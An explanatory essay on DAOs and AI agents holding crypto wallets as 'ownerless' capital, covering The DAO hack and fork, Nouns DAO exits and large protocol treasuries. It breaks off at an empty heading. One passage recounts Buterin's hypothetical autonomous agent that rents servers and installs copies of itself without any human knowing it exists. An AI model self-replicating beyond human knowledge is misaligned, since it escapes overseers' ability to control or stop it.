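# Decentralized autonomous organizations and AI agents with crypto wallets as capital without owners

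## How property can be held by code instead of a person

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its shared money in computer programs on a blockchain and votes on how to spend it. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study for the British government, puts the assets under DAOs' control in the billions of dollars. Since 2024 some AI agents (AI systems that act on their own toward a goal) have also had blockchain accounts, through which they have received, spent and sometimes lost money. Opening such an account takes no bank, registration or proof of identity, so the holder need not be a person or a company. This has led some people to imagine businesses with no owner, which would earn money, pay their own costs and reinvest the rest.

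### Balances and keys

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers around the world maintain together, without a central administrator. It lists addresses and the amount at each. In *Howells v Newport City Council*, Judge Keyser (2025) quoted an earlier appeal ruling that described a holding of bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, as "simply a number held at a certain digital address". A payment lowers the number at one address and raises it at another. Anyone can read the amounts, but nothing in the ledger ties an address to a person.

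A pair of keys keeps strangers from spending the balance. The public key identifies the address. The private key is a secret number, and whoever has it can sign payments out of that address. The network's computers can check the signature without seeing the private key. On Bitcoin, computers called miners gather new payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the block to the chain and collects fees and new coins. Each block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so any later change to an old payment would be detectable. No office can reverse a payment once the network has accepted it.

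A wallet is one or more addresses together with the keys that control them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines "owning" a bitcoin, in the technical sense, as being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The network checks that the signature is valid but not who made it, so a thief or a piece of software that has the key can spend the bitcoin as easily as the person who generated the key.

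### Money that no single key can move

Ethereum, the blockchain that made DAOs practical, has two types of account, according to the *Ethereum accounts* page on its website. Anyone with the private keys controls an ordinary account. The other type is controlled by a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and send funds by its own rules. A contract account has no private key, and its funds move only when the program's conditions are met.

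*DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote before the network opened, gives a small example. A customer puts $500 into a contract to pay for a website. When the builder reports that the site is done and the customer agrees, the program releases the money. If the builder gives up, the money goes back to the customer. If the two disagree, a judge they chose in advance decides after seven days. Until one of these things happens, neither the customer nor the builder can take the money.

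How much protection the code gives depends on how it is written. A programmer can leave in an administrator's key that overrides everything else, and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the money. Many groups use a simpler arrangement, the multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only when several keyholders sign, such as three out of five.

Control also depends on which assets the contract holds. Stablecoins are tokens with a fixed target value, usually one US dollar, and companies issue the largest of them. Allen and colleagues note that two of those companies, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. A company can therefore immobilize a treasury of these stablecoins even if no key opens the contract that holds it.

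### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose a DAO wants to pay a software developer $20,000 in stablecoins to look for flaws in its code. A member writes a proposal that states the sum, the developer's wallet address and the reason for the payment. Holders of the DAO's governance tokens, which are tradable and carry votes, then decide on it. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, they connect their wallets to a voting site, which records each wallet as for or against. Each token usually counts as one vote, so one holder of 10,000 tokens outweighs 9,999 people with one token each.

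If the proposal passes, the next step depends on how the founders built the DAO. In a fully automatic DAO, the proposal already contains the payment as code. A program called a governor contract runs that code, which transfers 20,000 from the treasury to the developer, and nobody can refuse to make the payment.

Often, though, a payment still depends on people after the vote. Many DAOs vote off the blockchain, on a platform called Snapshot, to save transaction fees. Some then pass the result to a governor contract. Others keep the treasury in a multi-signature wallet, where a handful of trusted signers read the result and make the payment. If enough signers refuse, the money does not move, though the token holders may be able to sue. Many DAOs also have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote that looks like fraud or a hostile takeover.

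A DAO's rules can give its members control of the treasury while five or six people make all the decisions. The Law Commission expects a DAO's original developers to keep some of the tokens, possibly most, and notes that turnout is often low.

### Title, control and gains

Capital is "ownerless" if it lacks a legal owner, a human controller, or a human entitled to its gains. With most property, there is no need to distinguish the three. A shopkeeper, for example, owns the shop, controls it and keeps the profits. On a blockchain, a wallet can easily lack one of the three and still have the other two.

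Courts and legislatures determine legal title, whatever the ledger shows. English judges already treated cryptocurrency as property when the UK Parliament passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which confirms that a digital thing can be the object of personal property rights even though it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt. The Act has no rule for deciding who owns a particular coin.

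When the key to a crypto wallet is lost, the wallet still has an owner, but nobody can control it. James Howells, an early Bitcoin user in Newport, Wales, says that he mined 8,000 bitcoin in 2009 and that the only copy of his private key was on a hard drive. In August 2013 he put that drive in a rubbish bag by mistake, and his partner took the bag to the city landfill. Howells sued the council for access to the drive. Judge Keyser held that the drive belonged to the council, because a 1974 law gives a waste authority ownership of whatever people deliver to its site. The council accepted that Howells owns the coins if his account is true.

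By the time BBC News published *Is this the end of the Newport tip Bitcoin saga?*, he had lost again in the Court of Appeal, given up the search, and announced plans for a new token backed by the unreachable coins. The 8,000 coins were worth about £9 million in late 2013 and £695 million when the article appeared, an increase that came entirely from the price of Bitcoin. Nobody can lend them, sell them or put them into a business, so they can rise in price but never produce anything.

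It is harder to say who owns a DAO treasury. If the members have not set up a company or other legal body, the DAO probably has no legal personality, in the Law Commission's view, and so cannot own assets itself. A court might treat the members as a partnership or an unincorporated association, or might find only a web of contracts between them. Many DAOs now avoid the question by using a legal wrapper, such as a company or foundation, to hold title. Voters and signers control the treasury even where its legal owner may be unclear.

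DAOs differ in who is entitled to the gains. A governance token may give its holder a share of income, a right to withdraw part of the treasury, or nothing beyond the vote. But holders who control a treasury can usually vote to pay themselves, so a token with no formal claim on the money may be worth nearly as much as one with a claim.

An AI agent can spend from a wallet while its developer keeps the key. The software picks what to buy and whom to pay, and on the ledger the payments look like the agent's own. But the key is in a file on a server that the developer rents, so the developer can copy it, send every coin to another address and switch the server off. Title most likely belongs to the developer too, since software is not a legal person, and so do the gains, unless the developer has promised them to someone else. The wallet therefore has an owner in all three senses, even though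 the developer has chosen not to step in.

Financial regulators look for an operator who runs the service and can answer for it. If no human could get at the key, they might not find one. Allen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue when no human directs an agent's transactions.

### From self-owning cars to DAOs

The Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn gave a talk on machines as economic agents at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on August 23, 2013. In *The Future of Money*, Duivestein (2014) drew on the talk to ask what would happen to companies if machines had their own bitcoin wallets and made business decisions. Hearn's main example was a driverless taxi with no owner, and BBC News' *Could driverless cars own themselves?* describes how he thought it would work.

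Passengers would post the trip they wanted on an online exchange, and the taxis would bid for it. Each car would use its fares to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. It would also hire human programmers to improve its software, and try each new version on half of its pick-ups before adopting it. Cars with spare money would pool it to order another car from a factory. The new car would give part of its profits to its "parents" until it had paid off what Hearn called a birth loan. A car that could not pay for fuel would go bankrupt and be scrapped. Hearn chose bitcoin because banks might refuse to take a car as a customer, whereas anyone or anything can have a bitcoin wallet.

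Hearn offered this as a thought experiment. He did not want the cars to accumulate wealth, so their software would limit profits to a small reserve, and passengers would get most of the benefit through cheaper rides. David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, doubted that the cars would last, because big fleets buy and build more cheaply and would out-compete a car on its own. Hearn also expected companies like Google and Uber to dominate the roads. Bailey's doubt about cost applies to any ownerless business that has to compete with owned ones.

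In the same year Buterin, the developer Daniel Larimer and others were discussing "decentralized autonomous corporations". These would have tradable shares and pay dividends to shareholders, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly history of the term. By 2014 many people were using such names loosely, so Buterin wrote his essay to sort them out. He classified organizations by what makes the decisions at the center and what does the work at the edges.

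| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Humans at the center | Ordinary organizations and "decentralized organizations" | Robots |
| Automation at the center | DAOs | Autonomous agents and full AI |

In a decentralized organization, people make the decisions and the blockchain enforces them. A DAO, as Buterin defined it, in some way makes decisions for itself, hires people for the tasks it cannot do, and has its own capital to reward them. He distinguished the two by whether a majority of members should be able to band together and take control, which a decentralized organization allows by design but which counts as a malfunction in a DAO. He thought Bitcoin just about qualified as a DAO, with a lapse in 2013 when the operators of large mining pools agreed in a chat room to abandon one branch of the ledger.

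Most organizations now called DAOs fail this test because token holders vote on how to spend the treasury, which puts humans at the center. The rest of the field has used the term more loosely, to mean a group that keeps shared funds in smart contracts and votes on how to use them.

Buterin also distinguished DAOs, where people make money by taking part rather than by investing, from decentralized autonomous corporations, which pay dividends to investors. He conceded that the distinction is murky, since people who hold a DAO's internal capital can profit when it rises in value.

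An autonomous agent, with no people at the center or the edges, is the nearest thing in the essay to capital that grows by itself. Buterin imagined a program that sells cloud computing. It starts on one rented server, and as profits increase it rents others and installs copies of itself on them. No human would need to know it existed. He counted such agents among the hardest things to create because their surroundings are hostile. For example, a dishonest hosting company could track down the copies and replace them with versions that cheat.

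### Where the surplus goes

Human owners eventually spend some of their profits, give them away or leave them to heirs, who do the same. A fund that owed its gains to nobody could reinvest all of them, and might in time outgrow funds that have to pay owners. This depends more on who has a claim to the gains than on who holds title or control. A fund with a legal owner and a human manager could still reinvest everything if neither could take money out. By contrast, nobody controls Howells's coins, but none of their gains are reinvested.

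How close a real DAO or agent comes to such a fund depends on the answers to five questions:

- Where did the money come from? Customers, investors, donors and a rise in the price of the fund's own token are very different sources, and only sales to customers show that the fund can earn a living.
- Who controls it? Besides keys and votes, this includes the power to change the code, freeze the tokens or turn off the server.
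- Who can claim it, whether in court, through refund and dividend rules in the code, or by voting themselves a payment?
- What happens to any surplus? The fund may reinvest it, pay it out or let it sit.
- Why did the fund survive or fail? A theft, a rush of members for the exit and a server bill larger than revenue are different ways to die, and some funds last only because people keep stepping in to help.

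## The DAO and Nouns DAO: how members took their money back

The DAO, an investment fund that opened on Ethereum in April 2016, was the first DAO to hold a large sum of money. Seven weeks later, before it had made any investments, an attacker began to empty it. The members recovered their money because most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers agreed to move it. In 2023, Nouns DAO, which had started in 2021, gave its members a formal way to leave, and within weeks departing members had taken more than half of the treasury.

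### The token sale and the split function

Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote The DAO's code and promoted the sale. The US securities regulator later investigated, and its report (SEC, 2017) is the fullest official account. Between April 30 and May 28, 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, Ethereum's own currency, worth about $150 million when the sale closed. Buyers paid 1 ether for 100 tokens at first and 1.5 ether by the end, according to Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026). Anything paid above 1 ether per 100 tokens went into a separate account, the ExtraBalance.

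Token holders were meant to act like the partners in a venture capital firm. A contractor who wanted money had to write the proposal as a smart contract and describe it on The DAO's website. The curators, a group of well-known Ethereum figures chosen by Slock.it, then had to approve the contractor's address. After that, holders voted in proportion to their tokens. A majority was enough if holders of at least 20 percent of the tokens took part, and larger requests needed a higher turnout. Any profits would go back to The DAO, whose holders could vote to pay them out or put them into new projects, but no proposal ever reached that stage.

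Christoph Jentzsch, Slock.it's lead programmer, worried that under majority voting, someone with 51 percent of the tokens could propose to send the whole treasury to themselves and win. He therefore included a split function, which let a member who disliked a proposal start a split and, after seven days, move a proportional share of the ether into a new "child DAO" with its own curator. The ether then had to stay there for about 27 days while the child DAO was open to new members. Members could not simply cash out because, according to the computer security blog Errata Security (2016), a departing member might still have a stake in investments that had not paid off yet and would need the child DAO to collect the returns.

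### How the attacker emptied it

The split function mistakenly paid a departing member before setting that member's balance to zero. To make the payment, it ran code the member had supplied. Because a program on Ethereum can call a function that is still running, the member's code could request a second split before the first had finished.

Suppose an attacker's tokens entitle them to 100 ether. The function moves 100 ether to the attacker's child DAO and runs the attacker's code, which calls the function again. Because the attacker's balance is still recorded as 100, the function moves another 100 ether, and this repeats until the attacker stops it. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or forge a signature.

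On June 17, 2016, someone used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, to a child DAO soon nicknamed the "Dark DAO". Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer scientists, put the value at about $53 million. But the Ethereum Foundation (2016), the nonprofit that supports the network's development, pointed out the same day that the 27-day wait also applied to the attacker. By late June, volunteer programmers had used the same flaw to move the rest of the ether to a "Whitehat DAO" for safekeeping, also without a vote by the members.

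Ethereum's developers had two ideas for getting the money back. The first was a "soft fork", a software update under which miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. They dropped it in late June, after researchers noticed that anyone could use the new rule to flood the network with transactions that took computation to check but cost nothing to send.

The second was a "hard fork", a change in the rules that splits the network in two unless everyone adopts it. On July 20, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the Dark DAO and the Whitehat DAO to a recovery contract, where holders could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether. The earlier blocks, including the attacker's transactions, stayed in the ledger. The specification in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* describes a single extra transfer out of a list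 of accounts, although Fortune (2016) called the change a full rollback. About 85 percent of miners were on the new chain that day, as Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), and 4.5 million ether had already gone back to token holders.

### The argument over reversal

Supporters of the fork considered the attack an obvious theft that they could still undo. The attacker could not yet spend the ether, so taking it back would not hurt anyone who had accepted it in trade. The sum was also big enough to matter to people who had never bought a DAO token. According to Unchained, the attacker had obtained 4.5 percent of all ether. Ethereum was less than a year old, and The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes the fear that a loss this large could derail it.

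Opponents said that the fork would destroy the reason for using a blockchain. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the day of the attack, asked how smart contracts would be any better than paper ones if people could revert them. Under The DAO's own terms, its code was the agreement, and on that reading the attacker had only done what the agreement allowed. The fork also raised a question of fairness, because a small project that lost its money to a bug could not expect the whole network to change its software. The people who rejected the fork kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, whose Declaration of Independence promised a blockchain free from "third party interference".

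The DAO's token holders formally controlled its money, subject to the curators, but in practice control lay with whoever could determine which ledger the world would treat as Ethereum. That group included the developers who wrote the update, the miners who ran it, and the exchanges and users who accepted the coins. As Wilcke wrote for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* (2016), neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. But Fortune reports that the developers lobbied for the fork, and six days after it, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the Foundation would put its resources behind the new chain.

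No one person can therefore override a contract that has no private key, but the network's operators still can if enough of them agree. They have been reluctant to do it again. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed some shared code and froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal for another rescue failed the next year. The DAO was an unusually easy case, with thousands of victims, one culprit and a month in which the money could not move. The operators would probably not intervene against a fund with no human controller unless it did comparable damage.

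### The members as investors

In July 2017, the SEC published its report on whether DAO tokens were securities. Securities include any arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The token holders had put in ether and expected a share of the returns. But they could also vote, so arguably the profits would come from their own efforts.

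The SEC found that voting rights did not give token holders meaningful control over The DAO. Holders could vote only on proposals the curators had approved, and they were too numerous, scattered and anonymous to act together. Slock.it had written the code, chosen the curators and presented itself as an expert available to help. The SEC therefore concluded that the tokens were securities and that The DAO should have registered the sale or qualified for an exemption. It brought no charges, but warned that securities law applies whatever technology a seller uses.

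That makes it hard to call The DAO ownerless. It had no company or foundation to hold legal title, so it is unclear who owned the treasury. But it had human promoters and gatekeepers, and thousands of people had a claim on its gains.

### The ether nobody claimed

Some members of The DAO never collected their ether. About 75,000 ether, then worth more than $220 million, was still unclaimed in January 2026, according to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*. Most of it, 70,500 ether, was in the ExtraBalance and belonged to people who had bought late in the sale at the higher prices. The rest was in a wallet that the former curators controlled.

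A 2016 blog post included a promise that unclaimed money would eventually support smart contract security. Everyone seems to have forgotten this until a researcher at a trading firm found the post. Griff Green, one of the volunteers who had rescued the ether in 2016, then announced a security fund with Buterin and others in charge. The fund stakes 69,420 ether, locking up the coins to help run the network in return for a yield. It gives the yield away and keeps the principal, most of which the original buyers can still claim.

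TheDAO Security Fund's first grant round, in April 2026, had 500 ether to distribute, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026). In the second round, applicants first had to raise a quarter of their budget from other donors. The Security Alliance, which responds to crypto thefts, sought $370,000 for three projects but had raised $206 after two months, according to Harrison's *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (2026). Publicity brought the total to about $47,000, but each project was still short of the threshold. By then the price of ether had fallen to $1,673, and the staked coins were worth about $116 million.

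Of the 12 million ether that The DAO raised, only this remnant became a lasting fund. People control it, and it probably has legal owners somewhere, but no investor takes the gains because the people with the best claim have not come forward in ten years.

### Nouns DAO and its discount

Nouns DAO raises money by selling memberships. Each day, a smart contract generates a Noun, a picture of a character in square glasses, and auctions it as a non-fungible token (NFT), a one-of-a-kind token. The full winning bid goes to the treasury, and the winner gets one vote on how to spend it. The ten founders took no cash from the auctions but received every tenth Noun. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that documents crypto's failures, members have voted to pay for short films, eyeglasses for children and a place in a Bud Light Super Bowl commercial. Few of these grants, which were meant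 to spread the Nouns brand, could earn anything back, and the treasury grew because new people kept paying to join.

Until 2023 a Noun's owner had no right to withdraw money from the treasury, and the price of a Noun soon fell below its share of that treasury. After about 107 auctions, a forum member named cateatpeanut calculated that the treasury held 14,601 ether, or about 122 ether per Noun, while the latest Nouns had sold for much less. A buyer has no reason to pay full price for a share of money they cannot withdraw and expect other members to spend on things they do not care about.

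Two developers, David Brai and Elad Mallel, designed the exit right, which they describe in *Introducing Nouns Fork* (2023). Members who want to leave place their Nouns in escrow. Once 20 percent of all Nouns are in escrow, anyone can trigger a fork, meaning a split in the DAO, not the blockchain. For the next seven days, other members can join the fork, and the original DAO cannot carry out any proposals. The leavers' share of the treasury then moves to a new DAO, where they receive copies of their old Nouns. Any member of the new DAO can leave alone at any time with a proportional share of its treasury, a move known as a "ragequit".

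Much like Jentzsch in 2016, Brai and Mallel wanted to protect a minority from a "tyrannical majority". They also wanted to let groups with different plans part on good terms. They considered allowing ragequits from the original DAO but decided against it because they wanted forks to be rare and feared "financial abuse" if individuals could leave whenever they liked. They acknowledged that hostile voters could follow the people fleeing them into the new DAO, so the new DAO needed to let individuals exit. The members approved the upgrade in August 2023.

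### How the arbitrage works

Suppose a DAO has 1,000 tokens and a treasury of $100,000, all in assets that others issued. Each token's share of the treasury, its "book value", is $100. The token sells for $70 because the market expects the DAO to waste some of the money. A trader buys 200 tokens for $14,000, exits with their $20,000 share of the treasury and makes $6,000.

The DAO now has 800 tokens and $80,000. Each remaining token is still backed by $100, so the members who stayed have lost nothing on paper. The trader's profit came from the people who sold at $70 when they could have waited and left with $100. But the project has a fifth less to spend, which *The Nouns Arb Game*, an analysis of the problem at Nouns, describes as a leak at the expense of future proposers. If the token still sells for $70, the next trader can repeat the trade, and this can continue until competition among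 buyers pushes the price close to $100 or the treasury is empty.

An exit right therefore limits how much a DAO can accumulate. If this DAO earns another $50 per token and keeps it, a member can leave with $150 and will stay only if membership seems worth at least that much. When investors don't trust a DAO, higher earnings therefore give members more reason to leave. A DAO that investors trust can keep growing because its tokens trade above book value, so members would get less by exiting than by selling their tokens.

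### The September 2023 fork

In mid-August 2023, the cheapest Nouns cost less than 30 ether. Traders who look for tokens priced below their share of a treasury, a strategy they call "risk free value", bought them up. One was the pseudonymous DCFGod, who owned 28 Nouns, according to CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for 'Rage Quit'* (2023). By September 8, departing members had passed the 20 percent threshold. CoinDesk also reports that the treasury held 30,620 ether, about $50 million, and that Nouns were trading near their book value of about 36.5 ether for the first time since December.

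By the time the fork closed on September 15, holders had withdrawn 472 of about 846 Nouns, or 56 percent, from the original DAO. They took about 16,750 ether with them, worth more than $27 million. They could then cash in each Noun for about 35.5 ether, so someone who had bought one for 30 ether a month earlier made about 18 percent before fees. The newsletter The Metaversalist estimated that the original DAO kept about 13,500 ether.

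Brai and Mallel had designed the fork to let a faction carry on separately, but hardly any of the members who left wanted to run a new DAO. More than 60 percent of them used it to cash out within days, according to The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork*. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that the new treasury fell to about 7,700 ether in three days. By the second fork a few weeks later, less than 1,000 ether was left.

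The members who left had a reasonable case. They had watched the DAO spend large sums on publicity with no clear return, and some complained of poor decisions and a lack of leadership. Members in the minority could not stop this, and before August they could leave only by selling at a discount. "Every DAO needs a minority protection mechanism," Mallel said in a video that CoinDesk quotes. On this view, the fork returned money that departing members no longer wanted the majority to spend, and those who stayed lost only the use of that money.

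Critics inside Nouns had objected to any refund. They argued that buyers had paid for a piece of art and a vote, and that the auction money now belonged to the project. In their view, giving each Noun a share of the treasury turned a cultural experiment into an investment fund, and any future income would attract people who wanted to withdraw it. They also argued that the traders had no interest in the project and, while waiting to leave, had a reason to vote against every grant, since each one reduced their payout.

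A disappointed founding member and a trader who bought in August would both cash out at once, so the speed of the withdrawals does not show who was right. Patricio Worthalter, a longtime holder, took out 24 Nouns' worth of ether in September and put his last 22 Nouns into the next fork. He had paid 113 ether for one of those 22, so he was not an arbitrageur. The exit right gave him a share of what remained, which was far less than he had paid.

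### What happened to Nouns afterwards

A week after the fork, members voted to make leaving easier by passing *Lower fork threshold to 10%* (Nouns DAO, 2023), which halved both the threshold and the waiting period. Brai and Mallel had chosen the original 20 percent threshold to discourage financial abuse, but it had given traders a reason to band together. According to the proposal, traders had to accumulate 20 percent of the Nouns before any of them could leave, and they formed a large voting bloc in the meantime; with a lower threshold, they would compete with each other, earn less and leave sooner.

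According to the same proposal, it was widely understood that Nouns needed to spend faster, since a smaller treasury would leave less to extract. Another proposal would have destroyed or liquidated part of the treasury at set intervals if members had not spent enough. It was heading for defeat, but it helped set off a second fork in October 2023. At least 62 Nouns and about 2,035 ether left in that fork, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again*. A fund that tries to grow by saving can hardly survive under these incentives if its own supporters think the best defence is to spend the savings.

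By August 2026 the treasury was down to about 4,000 ether, and a Noun still sold for less than its share of it.

| | Treasury (ether) | Book value per Noun | Market price per Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 14,601 | about 122 | well below 122 |
| August–September 2023 | 30,620 | about 36 | under 30, then close to 36 |
| April–August 2026 | about 4,000 | 2.8 | about 1.15 |

In April 2026 a small group of large holders passed a proposal, with only ten voters, that set a minimum bid of 2.8 ether in the daily auction to match book value. They argued that sales below book value diluted existing holders. For example, if ten Nouns share 28 ether and an eleventh sells for 1.15, each Noun's share drops from 2.8 to 2.65. They also complained that most bidders were speculators who had never voted. Peaster (2026), in *Nouns Is Dead, Long Live Nouns*, calls this a takeover and notes that the account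 behind the proposal had never voted either. According to Peaster, the group had also blocked other members' grants for months by withholding votes the proposals needed to reach the required turnout.

The auctions drew almost no bids because Nouns were available elsewhere for less than half the minimum. From April to mid-August, 101 of 102 auctions ended without a bid, according to *Fake World Assets* (gami, 2026), a proposal by an early member. *Resume the Proliferation* (Nouns DAO, 2026) would have returned the minimum to zero in May, on the grounds that some ether is better than none. It failed because too few holders voted, and a second attempt by members two weeks later also failed (Nouns DAO, 2026). In August, gami proposed lending 30 ether and 24 of the roughly 600 idle Nouns in the treasury to an online prize-draw game in return for a share of its fees. Holders rejected the proposal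 by 309 to 114.

Most of the remaining ether is staked, so Nouns DAO now gets its income from staking rewards instead of from new members. Its human controllers can still vote to spend or distribute the money, and their interest in book value suggests that they think of it as theirs.

The gap between 1.15 and 2.8 is proportionally wider than the one that attracted traders in 2023. If any single holder could leave with a full share, the gap should close within a week. But under the 2023 rules, the holders of a tenth of the Nouns in circulation have to leave together. A trader would need well over a hundred Nouns, and buying them would push up the price.

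### Treasuries without an exit

If a DAO has no exit right, a trader who buys at $70 cannot collect $100, so the discount can last for years. But whoever gathers enough votes can still have the treasury pay holders, as two campaigns in 2023 show.

Rook was a crypto trading service whose treasury was worth more than all its tokens at market price. "Risk free value" traders bought the token and argued for a break-up. In April 2023 the token holders voted to separate from the company that had built the service. Much of the treasury went to a new DAO, where holders could redeem their tokens.

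Aragon, which made software for running DAOs, resisted more strongly. Its treasury belonged to a legal wrapper, a Swiss association that had promised to hand it over to the token holders. Some holders, including the investment firm Arca, wanted Aragon to spend treasury money on buybacks, a form of payout in which a project buys its own tokens on the market. In May 2023 the association halted the transfer and said that a coordinated group was buying tokens to seize the funds. Six months later it gave in and announced that it would dissolve. It offered holders 86,343 ether, about $155 million, at a fixed rate per token. The association made that decision without a token vote.

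Legal title and control of the keys let Aragon's managers hold out for half a year. Without an exit right, the traders' campaign was slower and riskier, but the discount was large enough to compensate them for the extra time and risk. A treasury would be safe from this kind of pressure only if it were beyond the control of both token holders' votes and any board that might give in to those holders.

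The arbitrage also fails when a treasury consists mostly of the DAO's own token. Suppose the DAO reports $100 per token, but $90 of that is its own tokens and only $10 is stablecoins. A member who leaves gets $10 in real money and some tokens that have value only if other people still want them. If many members leave and sell at once, the price collapses. With the token trading at $70, nobody would give one up for $10, so raiders have little reason to target the treasury. Nouns avoids overstating its treasury's value by excluding the Nouns it holds when it calculates each member's share. Many larger DAOs report their own tokens at full market price, which makes their capital look much bigger than the amount they could spend.

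## Sky and Uniswap: what large protocols do with their income

Nouns DAO's income came from the bids of people who wanted to join. A few larger DAOs have paying customers because they run protocols, which are financial services on a blockchain. Sky, called MakerDAO until 2024, issues a stablecoin and lends it out. Uniswap is an exchange where people trade one token for another. In December 2025, Uniswap's token holders voted to use part of the exchange's trading fees for a "buyback and burn", which means buying their own token and destroying it. Less than three months later, Sky's token holders voted to put a reserve ahead of buybacks.

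### Big treasuries with little cash

By May 2025, 50,845 DAOs held crypto assets worth an estimated $16.9 billion, according to MyToken's *Top 15 DAOs, Ranked By Treasury Size*. The largest treasury belonged to Mantle, which runs a network built on top of Ethereum.

Most of this wealth probably consists of the DAOs' own tokens. Keyrock, a trading firm that sells treasury services to crypto projects, examined 25 large treasuries in February 2026. The treasuries reported $5.6 billion in total, but about 80 percent of that was in the projects' own tokens (the firm's own summary gives 86 percent), leaving only about $1 billion in other assets. Stablecoins, the most useful asset for paying salaries and suppliers, came to $230 million, and eleven of the 25 treasuries held less than 1 percent of their funds in stablecoins.

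| Treasury in 2026 | Reported total | Share in own token | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantle | $1.385 billion | 82% | $250 million |
| Uniswap | $1.05 billion | 99.9% | about $1 million |
| Gnosis (Ethereum software) | about $195 million | 76% | about $46 million |
| Aave (lending) | $125 million | 41% | about $74 million |

By this measure, Aave has about seventy times as much outside money as Uniswap, although its reported treasury is an eighth as large.

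A treasury's headline value can mean little when most of it is in the protocol's own token, as Mantle's was. Dubey's *Mantle (MNT) Secures Top Spot in DeFi Treasuries at $4B+* put the treasury at $4.025 billion, including $3.792 billion in Mantle's own token. By the 2026 snapshot in DefiLlama's *Mantle Treasury (MNT)*, the total had fallen by almost two-thirds, while holdings of other assets had risen slightly, from $233 million to $250 million.

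Keyrock compares Uniswap's treasury to "authorised equity inventory", meaning shares that a company may issue but has not sold. A company that may issue a million more shares at $50 each does not list $50 million among its assets, because it gets the money only if it finds buyers, who receive votes and a share of future profits in return. A DAO that sells tokens from its treasury is also raising new money from investors, and if it sells many at once, the price will fall before it finishes.

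Such tokens can still be used to pay for things. In July 2021 Uniswap's voters gave $20 million from the treasury to a lobbying group, the DeFi Education Fund, a decision that *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) calls somewhat controversial. MakerDAO created and auctioned new governance tokens in March 2020 to cover bad loans after the price of ether crashed. But a project tends to need money most when its token is cheap. Baptiste Cota of Midas, a company that offers on-chain investment products, told Keyrock that the people who vote on selling tokens also lose money when the sale pushes down the price. Keyrock would profit if more treasuries diversified, but anyone can check the treasuries' balances on the blockchain.

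### How Sky earns its income

People can borrow USDS, Sky's dollar stablecoin, as one way to get it. Suppose someone locks $200 of ether in a Sky contract and receives 100 newly created USDS. The borrower owes a stability fee, say 6 percent a year, and gets the ether back after repaying the 100 USDS plus the fee. If the price of ether drops until the collateral is worth too little to safely cover the loan, the program sells the ether to repay the loan and charges the borrower a penalty.

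People can also get USDS by trading in USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle. *Sky Abandons Static Vaults For Allocator Architecture* describes the program that makes these swaps as a conversion desk. The program also swaps USDS for USDC, so USDS should not fall far below a dollar while the program still has USDC.

Sky now does much of its lending through what it calls "agents". These are separate businesses in its network, such as Spark, Grove and Obex, and are unrelated to AI agents. They put money into crypto lending markets and, according to *Sky Protocol Reports Record Revenue as USDS Growth Accelerates*, into mortgages, energy projects and loans for AI chips. DefiLlama's *SKY* lists stability fees on all these loans as about 97 percent of gross revenue.

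Sky's main expense is interest. Holders of USDS can deposit it in a savings contract, which paid 3.6 percent a year from late May 2026. At the end of March, 6.5 billion of the 11.7 billion USDS in existence were in savings. Much like a bank, Sky lends money at a higher rate than it pays to take it in, and keeps the difference.

The research firm Four Pillars thinks this difference will stay small, because lending earns only slightly more than deposits cost. If Sky doubled its loans from $12.6 billion to $25 billion, its revenue and interest bill would both double, so the surplus would grow only in proportion to the loans. Sky's results have been a little better than that. The share of revenue left after interest and similar costs rose from 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 49 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

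These accounts come from the Sky Frontier Foundation, which promotes Sky and describes itself as independent of it. Gross revenue in 2025 was $338 million, up 10 percent, according to Sky Frontier Foundation's *Sky Ecosystem Q4 Update and 2026 Outlook Summary* (2026), so the figure for 2024 must have been about $307 million. Operating expenses fell by 63 percent over the same year. Then, in the first three months of 2026, Sky took in $123.8 million, as Sky Frontier Foundation's *Sky Ecosystem Q1 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) shows. Out of each dollar:

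- about 51 cents went on the direct costs of the business, probably for the most part interest to savers
- about 12 cents went on other expenses
- about 37 cents, or $46 million in total, was surplus.

Sky lost $13.5 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to the foundation's press release, *Sky Protocol Achieves Record $123.79M Gross Revenue and $46M Protocol Surplus* (2026). It finished that year with a surplus of about $50 million and earned more than $66 million in the first five months of 2026.

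According to Makena (2026), the foundation reported record revenue for June, at an annual rate of $419 million. But first-quarter revenue works out to $495 million a year, so the foundation must have calculated the two figures differently.

### Treasury bills and the people who hold them

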